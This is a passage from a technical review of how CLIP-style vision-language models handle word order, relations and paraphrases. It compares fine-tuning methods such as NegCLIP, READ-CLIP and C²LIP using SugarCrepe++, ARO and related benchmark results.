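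None of these comparisons can isolate a cause. Dumpala and colleagues acknowledge that doing so would require training a separate model for each setting, changing one thing at a time. This is very expensive for CLIP-sized models, so the few controlled experiments use tiny ones.

### A small model that learns left and right

Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026) ran such an experiment in *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*. Each picture is a row of ten pixels, and each object is a number from 1 to 20 that fills one pixel. A caption reads "17 is on the left of 19". They trained small image and text encoders from scratch with CLIP's loss, and left five of the objects out of every two-object training picture. They then tested whether the model could pick the right caption for pictures of two of those five objects.

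The models learned the relation and applied it to the new pairs. Training on more kinds of object helped a lot, while training on more arrangements of the same objects made little difference. The team then examined a simplified one-layer version. Some of its attention heads always attended more to the object on the right, whichever object it was, and others to the one on the left. Removing the effect of position on attention cut accuracy to about 50%, because the model could still identify the two objects but not which side each was on.

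CLIP's loss can therefore teach a model to use word order. The main difference from web data is probably that a model can't do well here while ignoring order. The training set contains every pair of objects in both orders, each with its own pictures and captions. In one setting, the set has 2,200 pictures and each batch has 50, so a two-object picture shares its batch with a picture of the same objects in reverse about one time in five. An encoder that ignored order could not tell their captions apart, which would regularly raise its loss.

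In another experiment, Yamamoto and colleagues gave each two-object picture two equivalent captions, such as "17 is on the left of 19" and "19 is on the right of 17". The model passed only if it scored both captions above all the others. This is close to a paraphrase test, because the two captions differ in both the relation word and the order of the nouns.

With a one-layer text encoder, the model found the right pair of objects but couldn't pick out the two true captions. With a second layer, it could, again on pairs it hadn't seen. The team attributes the failure to the one-layer encoder's limited capacity and doesn't explain how the two-layer encoder works.

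Simple algebra suggests why one layer has trouble. Suppose an encoder adds one contribution for the order of the nouns and another for the relation word. Writing v for a caption's vector, L for "is on the left of" and R for "is on the right of", it would follow that

$$v(17\,L\,19) + v(19\,R\,17) = v(17\,R\,19) + v(19\,L\,17)$$

because each side contains both orders and both relation words once. The two captions on the left mean the same, so they should share a vector, and so should the two on the right. But then twice the first vector equals twice the other, and all four captions have the same vector. An encoder that only adds can't group these captions by meaning. It has to let the relation word change how it uses the order of the nouns. A one-layer encoder can do this only in a limited way, whereas in a two-layer encoder the relation word and the nouns can interact before the end marker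 collects the result.

CLIP's text encoder has twelve layers, so a lack of depth can't explain its failures on such captions. The experiment suggests instead that the cause is the training data, which rarely requires the model to tell two arrangements apart. But the experiment's setup is very different from CLIP's, since its captions follow one fixed pattern and its model went through the same small set of pictures 10,000 times.

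### Is one shared vector enough?

Some researchers think the problem lies in the geometry of the space that images and text share. Yamamoto and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Kang and colleagues as showing that the geometry of CLIP's space fundamentally limits spatial reasoning. In their own work, Yamamoto and colleagues show that such limits don't prevent a CLIP-style model from learning left and right in a small world.

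Storage isn't the obstacle for ordinary captions, since Kamath and colleagues could rebuild 92.9% of their test captions from single vectors made for that purpose. The harder constraint is that everything in the vector competes for influence on the cosine. Suppose a caption's vector has length 1 and the part that represents a relation accounts for a share w of its squared length. If changing the relation replaces that part with an unrelated one of the same size, the cosine between the old and new captions is

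$$\cos = 1 - w$$

Garg and Shani's average cosine of 0.992 when a relation was changed would correspond to a share of 0.8%, and their 0.943 when a colour was changed would correspond to 5.7%. These figures are rough because CLIP's vectors don't divide neatly into parts.

Raising the share for relations lowers the share for something else, such as the names of objects. Consistent with this, the matrix that Koishigarina and colleagues added to CLIP improved the matching of properties to objects but lowered accuracy on ImageNet. A single vector can thus represent relations, but training a model mostly to tell pictures apart by their contents does little to make it give relations much weight.

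### Models that write their answers

Generative models, which read a caption token by token and write an answer, provide a second control because they don't have to compress the caption into one vector. In 2024, Dumpala and colleagues showed OpenAI's GPT-4o each SugarCrepe++ picture with the three captions and asked which one didn't match. When it had to choose one, it was right on 96% of the replaced objects, 84% of the replaced relations and 68% of the swapped objects. When it could also answer "none", its score on swapped objects fell to 47–48%, depending on the question's wording. The false caption was always listed first, so any habit of choosing the first option would have raised these scores. The result doesn't describe current models. In *PSF-Med*, rewording a question changed generative models' answers, but that study also used pictures, so we can't tell whether the models misread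 the wording or the image. A fairer control would give a current model the three captions in random order, without the picture, and ask which two mean the same.

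## Which changes in training make the encoders follow meaning?

Fine-tuning, which continues a finished model's training on a smaller dataset, can raise CLIP ViT-B/32's average text-only score on SugarCrepe++ from 47% to about 66%. Nearly all of that gain comes from ordinary fine-tuning on COCO captions. Special methods, which add look-alikes, paraphrases or grammar to the training, mostly improve how well the model matches captions to pictures, and many of them make it worse at sorting photographs into categories.

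### Putting look-alikes into the batch

An encoder that ignores word order rarely pays for it under CLIP's loss, because a training batch rarely contains two captions with the same words. Yuksekgonul and colleagues proposed a remedy called NegCLIP, which puts such captions into every batch:

1. For each caption, a program swaps two nouns, adjectives, adverbs or longer phrases. "The horse is eating the grass and the zebra is drinking the water" becomes "The zebra is eating the grass and the horse is drinking the water".
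2. For each picture, the program picks one of the three pictures in the collection that CLIP rates as most similar, and adds it to the batch with its own caption and look-alike.
3. Each picture then has to pick its caption from all the captions and all the look-alikes. The look-alikes don't have to pick a picture, because none matches them.

With T⁻ for the look-alikes' embeddings, the half of the loss in which pictures choose captions becomes:

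$$L_{\text{pictures}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{\cos(I_i,T_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[e^{\cos(I_i,T_j)/\tau}+e^{\cos(I_i,T^-_j)/\tau}\right]}$$

In the invented batch of three pictures, the right caption for the horse picture had a share of 0.67 and a loss of 0.41. An encoder that ignored word order would give each look-alike the same vector as its original, so every term in the denominator would appear twice. The share would halve to 0.33, and the loss would rise by log 2, to 1.10. The other half of the loss wouldn't change, so the average of the two would rise by 0.35 in every batch. That is thousands of times what one pair of same-word captions adds in ordinary training.

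Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 this way on COCO. On ARO, accuracy rose from about 60% to 81% for swapped nouns and from 62% to 71% for swapped attributes. They report no substantial loss on three classification tests and two caption-search tests.

Dumpala and colleagues compared NegCLIP with CLIP on both versions of SugarCrepe. Each cell gives CLIP's score, then NegCLIP's.

| Score (%) | SugarCrepe | SugarCrepe++ image-text | SugarCrepe++ text-only |
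|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped objects | 59.2 → 75.4 | 45.2 → 55.3 | 19.7 → 34.7 |
| Swapped attributes | 65.0 → 76.9 | 45.2 → 58.0 | 33.0 → 56.5 |
| Replaced objects | 90.9 → 93.9 | 86.8 → 89.5 | 83.7 → 94.6 |
| Replaced attributes | 80.3 → 87.2 | 65.6 → 69.4 | 59.1 → 76.3 |
| Replaced relations | 70.5 → 74.5 | 56.3 → 52.3 | 38.6 → 51.6 |

NegCLIP's text-only scores are higher on every kind of change, but its 34.7% on swapped objects is only at the level of guessing. On these items, the fine-tuning stopped the encoder from favouring the look-alike but did not make it reliably favour the paraphrase.

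For replaced relations, in the last row, NegCLIP ranks the original caption above the look-alike more often than CLIP does, but it ranks both true captions above the look-alike less often. It must therefore rank the paraphrase below the look-alike more often. Another team later reran both models and found the same drop in how often both true captions rank above the look-alike, from 56.5% for CLIP to 52.6% for NegCLIP.

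### Edits that keep the meaning

One explanation is that training on look-alikes teaches a model to mark down any edited caption. Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues, in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, presented at a computer-vision conference in 2024, tested this directly. (Amita Kamath also led the study that rebuilt captions from their vectors.)

Their test has 56,191 images, each with an original caption, a look-alike from an older benchmark and a new caption that makes a small edit without changing the meaning. There are two kinds of edit:

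- **Replacements (27,443).** "Cutting board next to pan" becomes "cutting board near pan", while the look-alike reads "cutting board far from pan". The team wrote one fixed substitute for each of 14 common relations and 24 common attributes.
- **Swaps (28,748).** "The crouched cat and the open door" becomes "the open door and the crouched cat", while the look-alike has an open cat and a crouched door.

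These paraphrases are close to the original in both wording and meaning, a combination that SugarCrepe++ does not include. The scoring rule is the same as in the image-text test. Two experts agreed on the correct ranking for 97 of 100 sampled replacements and all 100 sampled swaps.

CLIP ViT-B/32 scored 14.9 percentage points lower on replacements than it did on the older two-caption version, and 10.9 points lower on swaps. Seven fine-tuned versions of CLIP dropped by up to 38.7 points. The second comparison makes the test harder for any model, and a guesser's score would fall from 50% to 33.3%, a drop of 16.7 points. CLIP ViT-B/32's drops are smaller than that, but the largest drop among the fine-tuned versions is greater.

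A better measure is how often each true caption beats the look-alike. Kamath and colleagues report how often the original wins, how often both win, and how often exactly one wins, which is enough to calculate how often the paraphrase wins. With CLIP on replacements, the original wins 61.6% of the time and both win 46.8%, so only the original wins 14.8%. Exactly one wins 23.2% of the time, so only the paraphrase wins 8.4%. Including the cases where both win, the paraphrase beats the look-alike 55.2% of the time.

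| Beats the look-alike (%) | Replacements: original | Replacements: paraphrase | Replacements: both | Swaps: original | Swaps: paraphrase | Swaps: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 61.6 | 55.2 | 46.8 | 60.5 | 60.4 | 49.6 |
| NegCLIP | 68.6 | 57.1 | 52.1 | 70.9 | 68.9 | 56.7 |
| SVLC | 76.6 | 52.3 | 44.5 | 72.4 | 71.6 | 61.6 |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6 | 50.3 | 48.9 | 72.0 | 71.8 | 61.1 |
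| The team's model, look-alikes only | 73.9 | 58.5 | 55.7 | 74.3 | 71.8 | 60.5 |
| The team's model, look-alikes and paraphrases | 69.0 | 63.9 | 58.0 | 73.2 | 71.9 | 61.1 |

SVLC was trained on look-alike captions with one phrase replaced. DAC-LLM was trained on these plus several captions that a language model wrote for each picture.

DAC-LLM has the highest score in the first column, but when choosing between a paraphrase and a look-alike, both edited captions, it does no better than chance and worse than plain CLIP. This is strong evidence that it learned to recognise the original caption rather than its meaning.

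With swaps, however, the original and the paraphrase beat the look-alike about equally often, and both do so more often than in CLIP. Kamath and colleagues conclude that training on look-alikes makes models brittle in general, but their figures support this much better for replacements than for swaps.

The wording of the paraphrases may explain the difference. "The open door and the crouched cat" is as natural as the original, so it shows no sign of editing. Replacements are often odd because each word got the same substitute everywhere, which produced "plane flying in ivory sky" and "upright cow". Some of the penalty may therefore be for rare wording rather than for editing itself.

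### How a model learns to distrust edits

In fine-tuning with look-alikes alone, every edited caption the model sees is false. The loss lowers the score of each one. Two rules fit such data equally well:

- Lower the score if the edit changed what the caption describes.
- Lower the score if the caption looks edited.

The second is easier to learn, and nothing in the training data contradicts it. In an example from Kamath and colleagues, CLIP scores a picture of brown grass 0.236 for "brown grass", 0.240 for "blue grass" and 0.249 for "chestnut grass", so it wrongly ranks blue above brown. A model fine-tuned with look-alikes gives the same captions 0.152, 0.143 and 0.134. It ranks brown above blue, but it ranks chestnut, a true description, last.

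In the same example, all three scores dropped, including the original caption's. Across the replacement items, DAC-LLM's average score for an original caption is 0.160, compared with CLIP's 0.234. A data filter that switched from CLIP to such a model but kept the cut-off chosen for CLIP would reject many good pairs.

### Training on both kinds of edit

Kamath and colleagues propose training the model on edits that keep a caption's meaning as well as edits that change it, so that signs of editing no longer predict that a caption is false. They used Llama 2, an open language model, to make a small meaning-preserving edit to each of 591,753 COCO captions, and an existing procedure to make a similarly worded but false version of each. They then fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on the original captions and both edited sets.

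The share of items on which both true captions outscore the look-alike rose from 46.8% to 58.0% for replacements and from 49.6% to 61.1% for swaps. Most of that gain came from training on look-alikes, since the model trained without paraphrases reached 55.7% and 60.5%. But the paraphrases changed how the model fails. On replacements, the look-alike scored between the two true captions on 16.9% of items, down from 21.0% without paraphrases.

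Fine-tuning on paraphrases without look-alikes doesn't make the encoder follow meaning. A model trained this way picked the original over the look-alike only 58.5% of the time on replacements, less often than CLIP. It learned the opposite shortcut of ignoring edits even when they change the meaning.

The benefit also doesn't carry over from one kind of edit to another. A model trained only on swaps, with both look-alikes and paraphrases, passed 51.6% of the replacement items, and one trained only on replacements passed 55.6% of the swap items. Both scored well below the model trained on both kinds of edit. The models seem to learn which particular edits are harmless, so it is doubtful that they would cope with passives or reordered clauses.

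Kamath and colleagues report no overall loss on three classification tests and two caption-search tests. They didn't run a text-only test, so their results don't show whether the paraphrases' vectors moved closer to those of the originals.

### Pulling paraphrases together

READ-CLIP, the model from *Enhancing Compositional Reasoning in CLIP via Reconstruction and Alignment of Text Descriptions*, does compare captions with captions. Its developers fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on 100,000 COCO samples with three losses added together. The main one is a version of NegCLIP's, with three look-alikes per picture. A sentence-alignment loss, with half the weight of the main one, compares captions with paraphrases. If T is a caption's embedding and T′ that of its paraphrase, it is:

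$$L_{\text{align}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{\cos(T_i,T'_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\cos(T_i,T'_j)/\tau}}$$

This loss has the same form as CLIP's, with paraphrases in place of pictures. For example, suppose the caption "The cat is under the table" is in a batch of three, with invented cosines and τ = 0.1.

| Paraphrase in the batch | Cosine with the cat caption | e^(cos/τ) |
|---|---|---|
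| "The table is above the cat" | 0.70 | 1,097 |
| "The trolley is being pulled by a white horse" | 0.30 | 20 |
| "Couple of boats and a tractor located next to the water" | 0.20 | 7 |

The correct paraphrase accounts for 1,097 of the total 1,124, a share of 0.976, so the loss for this caption is only 0.025. Further training would change little for this caption.

If the look-alike "The cat is above the table" has a cosine of 0.90 with the caption, the item fails the text-only test, because the paraphrase's cosine is only 0.70. The loss is still 0.025, because the look-alike isn't in the sum. If it were, the paraphrase's share would fall to 0.12 and the loss would rise to 2.13. The alignment loss therefore has the same weakness as CLIP's. It only trains the encoder to place a caption closer to its own paraphrase than to sentences about horses and tractors, and the nouns are enough for that.

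The pairs aren't always true paraphrases either. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrote every COCO caption. But training picks the second caption at random from all the human and rewritten captions of the same picture, and many of these don't mean the same thing as the first.

For its third loss, READ-CLIP has a frozen T5 language model decode a caption's vector into another caption of the same picture, and uses the error to train the text encoder. When the decoder had to reproduce the original caption, the text-only score fell during training, and the cosine between the two true captions fell steadily. Rewarding a vector for storing exact words pushes paraphrases apart. With a different caption as the target, the score stayed much more stable.

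### What ordinary fine-tuning does

READ-CLIP averages 66.2% across the five kinds of item on the text-only test, against 46.7% for CLIP. The READ-CLIP paper also reports controls that show where the gain comes from. Every fine-tuned model in the table used 100,000 COCO samples and five passes through the data.

| Average score on SugarCrepe++ (%) | Image-text | Text-only |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 60.0 | 46.7 |
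| Ordinary CLIP loss | 66.2 | 66.5 |
| Look-alikes | 69.3 | 66.0 |
| Look-alikes and decoder | 69.7 | 64.8 |
| Look-alikes and alignment | 70.2 | 67.0 |
| Look-alikes, decoder and alignment (READ-CLIP) | 69.8 | 66.2 |

Fine-tuning with CLIP's ordinary loss, without look-alikes or rewritten captions, raised the text-only score by almost 20 points. The resulting model scored slightly higher than READ-CLIP. Adding the alignment loss to the model with look-alikes raised its score by one point. That gain could be chance, because the sampling error on these averages is about 0.8 points and each model was trained only once.

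One probable reason is that COCO has several captions for each picture, and training picks one at random each time. Over several passes, training moves the embeddings of differently worded captions towards that of the same picture. In CLIP's original training, most pictures had a single caption, so training did little to bring different wordings together. COCO's captions are also plain descriptions, like those in SugarCrepe++, which come from COCO.

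The training data's similarity to the test can't be the whole explanation, because fine-tuning on Flickr30k also helps. Dumpala and colleagues tested X-VLM before and after fine-tuning it to match pictures with captions. On replaced relations, its text-only score rose from 47.9% to 62.9% with COCO and to 59.9% with Flickr30k. On swapped objects, it rose only from 18.9% to 21.1% with COCO and to 21.5% with Flickr30k, still well below chance. Training on several captions of the same scene seems to help an encoder handle new wording, but not changes in who does what.

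Look-alikes have a clear effect when there is a picture, accounting for about three of the points in the image-text column. On CREPE, an older test of pictures with many look-alikes, ordinary fine-tuning lowered CLIP's score from 23.9% to 15.5%, while READ-CLIP reached 41.5%.

The developers also tested how much paraphrase quality matters by replacing some of the paraphrases with unrelated captions. With 10% replaced, the text-only score fell from 66.2% to 64.7% and the image-text score from 69.8% to 67.1%. A model trained without the alignment loss scored 64.8% and 69.7%, so at that level of replacement the loss did not improve the text-only score and lowered the image-text score, though the developers describe the method as reasonably robust. Nobody checked GPT-4o mini's paraphrases. If its mistakes resemble those that Mistral made for SugarCrepe++, where it swapped the nouns but kept the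 relation, some of the paraphrases would be look-alikes, and the loss would teach the encoder to treat opposites as equivalent.

### Making the image side tolerate synonyms

*SynCLIP* (2026) deals with rewording without changing the text encoder. It concerns object detection, in which a model has to find and outline the things that a word names. Detectors built on CLIP handle synonyms badly. One of them, based on an earlier method called DeCLIP, scored 41.0 on categories without labelled training examples. When the testers replaced names such as "zebra" with synonyms, it scored 31.5. (The measure, average precision, runs from 0 to 100.)

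SynCLIP computes the cosine between a word's vector and the vector of each patch of the picture, which gives a map of where the word applies. It trains the image encoder so that its map for "dog" resembles the map that a frozen copy produces for a longer text that lists "dog", "puppy", "canine" and a definition. A separate vision model helps sharpen the maps. The training set has 118,287 COCO pictures and 11,558 names and definitions for 1,234 categories.

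When SynCLIP was tested with synonyms, its score on the same categories fell from 43.6 to 39.2, less than half the older detector's drop. But its training vocabulary includes all of COCO's category names along with synonyms, so the test may have used some of the synonyms from its training.

SynCLIP freezes the text encoder, so "zebra" and "striped horse" keep the vectors they had before, and its text-only scores would equal CLIP's. The method makes a detector more consistent when a name is reworded, which may be all a user needs, but it doesn't make the encoder represent meaning any better. It also operates on names of single objects, where word order hardly matters.

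### Short phrases instead of look-alikes

Pham and colleagues doubt that training on look-alikes is the right approach, because the gains often don't carry over to look-alikes made in other ways. Their method, C²LIP (March 2026), uses no look-alikes. It fine-tunes SigLIP ViT-B/16 on about three million web pictures whose captions were replaced with richer ones.

They argue that a long caption names so many things that a bag of words is enough to find its picture. A short phrase such as "a red couch" is harder, because another picture in the batch may well contain a couch and something else that is red. To match the phrase with the right picture, the model has to represent that the couch itself is red.

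C²LIP uses a standard language tool to split each caption into noun phrases and adds two losses to SigLIP's own. One matches the picture's vector with every phrase in its caption. The other uses each phrase to pick out the relevant patches of the picture and matches it with those alone. This second loss is meant to teach the model which colour belongs to which object before the final vector mixes all the patches together. Both losses apply only during training, so the finished model runs the same way as SigLIP.

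Pham and colleagues report the best results among comparable models on SugarCrepe and SugarCrepe++, better caption search than SigLIP, and a modest drop on ImageNet. They attribute the drop to narrower training data and to a difference in what the tests measure, since attending to the main object helps on ImageNet while attending to the whole scene helps on the other tests.

The two losses work on one noun phrase at a time. Like matching phrases with image crops, they therefore don't directly train the model to distinguish captions with swapped objects.

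### Replacing the text encoder

All these methods keep CLIP's text encoder or its design. Another option is to replace the encoder with a large language model, which already represents language well. The CLIP model that uses one was the steadiest under paraphrase in Tran and Rossetto's search tests. The sentence encoders built on Llama and Mistral far outscore CLIP on replaced relations but do little better than guessing on swapped objects. A language model should therefore help much more with relation words than with word order, unless the training that connects it to pictures also rewards word order.

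Lo, Hawashin and colleagues (2025), in *DisCoCLIP*, took the opposite approach and built grammar into the encoder. A parser, which is a program that works out a sentence's grammatical structure, first analyses the caption. Each word then gets an array of numbers whose shape depends on its grammatical role. A noun is a vector, an adjective is a matrix that turns one noun vector into another, and a verb with a subject and an object is a three-dimensional array V. If s is the subject's vector and o the object's, the caption's vector c is:

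$$c_k = \sum_{i,j} s_i\,V_{ijk}\,o_j$$

The subject and the object enter through different dimensions of V, so "a woman holds a puppy" and "a puppy holds a woman" generally get different vectors. In a bag-of-words version, which multiplies the word vectors number by number, the two captions get the same vector.

Lo and colleagues kept CLIP's image encoder frozen and trained only the word arrays, using the ordinary contrastive loss without look-alikes. They compared four designs on three tests. In SVO-Probes, the model chooses which of two pictures fits a caption, and the pictures differ in the subject, verb or object. SVO-Swap, their own test, has 95 captions with subject and object exchanged. ARO is the older test of swapped attributes and nouns. Guessing scores 50% on all three.

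| Accuracy (%) | SVO-Probes | SVO-Swap | ARO, attributes | ARO, relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 81.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Word order without grammar | 78.4 | 84.2 | 63.1 | 52.7 |
| Grammar, one rule for combining all words | 83.7 | 47.4 | 55.1 | 52.4 |
| Grammar, separate arrays for verbs and adjectives | 83.6 | 93.7 | 70.0 | 55.8 |
| CLIP | 82.4 | 57.9 | 61.0 | 51.5 |
| BLIP | 91.6 | 36.8 | 78.5 | 52.9 |

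The bag-of-words model nearly matches CLIP on SVO-Probes, which shows how little that test depends on word order. On SVO-Swap, the best design scores far above CLIP, and the gap is too large to be chance even with 95 items. But encoding grammar isn't enough, because the design with a single combining rule scored at chance on SVO-Swap, below the design that tracked only word order.

Lo and colleagues trained their encoder on part of SVO-Probes and ARO and tested it on the rest. CLIP had no such training, so the comparison favors their encoder. Even so, their best design reached only 55.8% on ARO's relations.

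DisCoCLIP also can't replace CLIP's text encoder in general use. Each word needs its own trained array, so for SVO-Probes the team removed every item containing a word that appeared fewer than 50 times. They don't report results on ordinary classification or caption search. The small vocabulary partly explains why the SVO-Probes encoder needs only 537,600 parameters, compared with 63 million for CLIP's.

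The team didn't test paraphrases, and the design doesn't guarantee that the encoder will treat them alike. The passive "a puppy is held by a woman" has a different grammatical structure from "a woman holds a puppy", so the encoder combines different arrays in a different order. Only training could make the two results agree. An encoder built around syntax may even be more likely to separate sentences that differ only in form.

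### How far the best scores are from people's

The READ-CLIP team tested its model and competing models on SugarCrepe++ in 2025. The table gives text-only scores, with image-text scores in brackets, and includes human and FLAVA scores from Dumpala and colleagues. FSC-CLIP and CE-CLIP are fine-tuned with look-alikes and extra losses, and Triplet-CLIP also uses pictures generated to match its look-alikes. The last column shows ImageNet accuracy, which the READ-CLIP team measured.

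| Score (%) | Swapped objects | Swapped attributes | Replaced objects | Replaced attributes | Replaced relations | Average | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.7 (100) | 93.3 (96.7) | 95 or 97 (100) | 98.3 (100) | 96.7 (100) | 96.4 (99.3) | – |
| READ-CLIP | 41.2 (62.9) | 56.8 (66.2) | 97.6 (90.1) | 77.3 (72.2) | 58.0 (57.5) | 66.2 (69.8) | 51.5 |
| FSC-CLIP | 29.0 (55.1) | 56.3 (60.4) | 96.3 (90.4) | 83.5 (73.5) | 56.8 (60.1) | 64.4 (67.9) | 59.2 |
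| NegCLIP | 33.1 (54.7) | 56.6 (58.1) | 94.6 (89.8) | 76.4 (69.7) | 51.7 (52.6) | 62.5 (65.0) | 60.9 |
| Triplet-CLIP | 24.9 (39.2) | 43.2 (48.5) | 92.3 (87.0) | 74.1 (71.7) | 52.3 (62.3) | 57.4 (61.7) | 54.8 |
| CE-CLIP | 26.5 (40.0) | 42.8 (40.5) | 89.6 (81.9) | 74.2 (62.4) | 52.0 (53.5) | 57.0 (55.7) | 49.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 19.2 (45.8) | 32.7 (45.0) | 83.7 (87.0) | 59.3 (65.7) | 38.6 (56.5) | 46.7 (60.0) | 63.4 |
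| FLAVA | 45.2 (54.4) | 57.8 (59.2) | 94.4 (89.6) | 72.5 (73.4) | 58.0 (60.1) | 65.6 (67.3) | – |

From the captions alone, READ-CLIP does as well as people on replaced objects. It trails people by 21 points on replaced attributes and by 37 to 56 points on everything else. On swapped objects it scores 41.2%, which is 2.6 standard errors above guessing. FLAVA's is the only other score in that column that is clearly above guessing.

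Fine-tuning brings smaller gains when the test includes a picture, and almost no gain for replaced relations. READ-CLIP scores one point higher than CLIP there, while NegCLIP and CE-CLIP score lower than CLIP.

Every fine-tuned model in the table is worse than CLIP at classifying ImageNet photographs, and READ-CLIP loses 12 points. Over 23 classification tests, average accuracy is 55.8% for CLIP, 54.6% for NegCLIP and 48.8% for READ-CLIP. The largest drops are on fine distinctions, such as between models of car, where accuracy fell from 59.7% for CLIP to 39.6% for READ-CLIP. COCO's captions use "car" rather than the make, so some of the drop probably comes from the narrow training data rather than the added loss functions. The results don't show how much each contributes, because the team didn't report these scores for CLIP fine-tuned with its ordinary loss.

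Some models do about as well without being fine-tuned for these tests. FLAVA, from 2022, averages 65.6% on the text-only test, less than a point below READ-CLIP. Angle-Llama, a sentence encoder built on Llama, averages 69.0% and was not trained on images.
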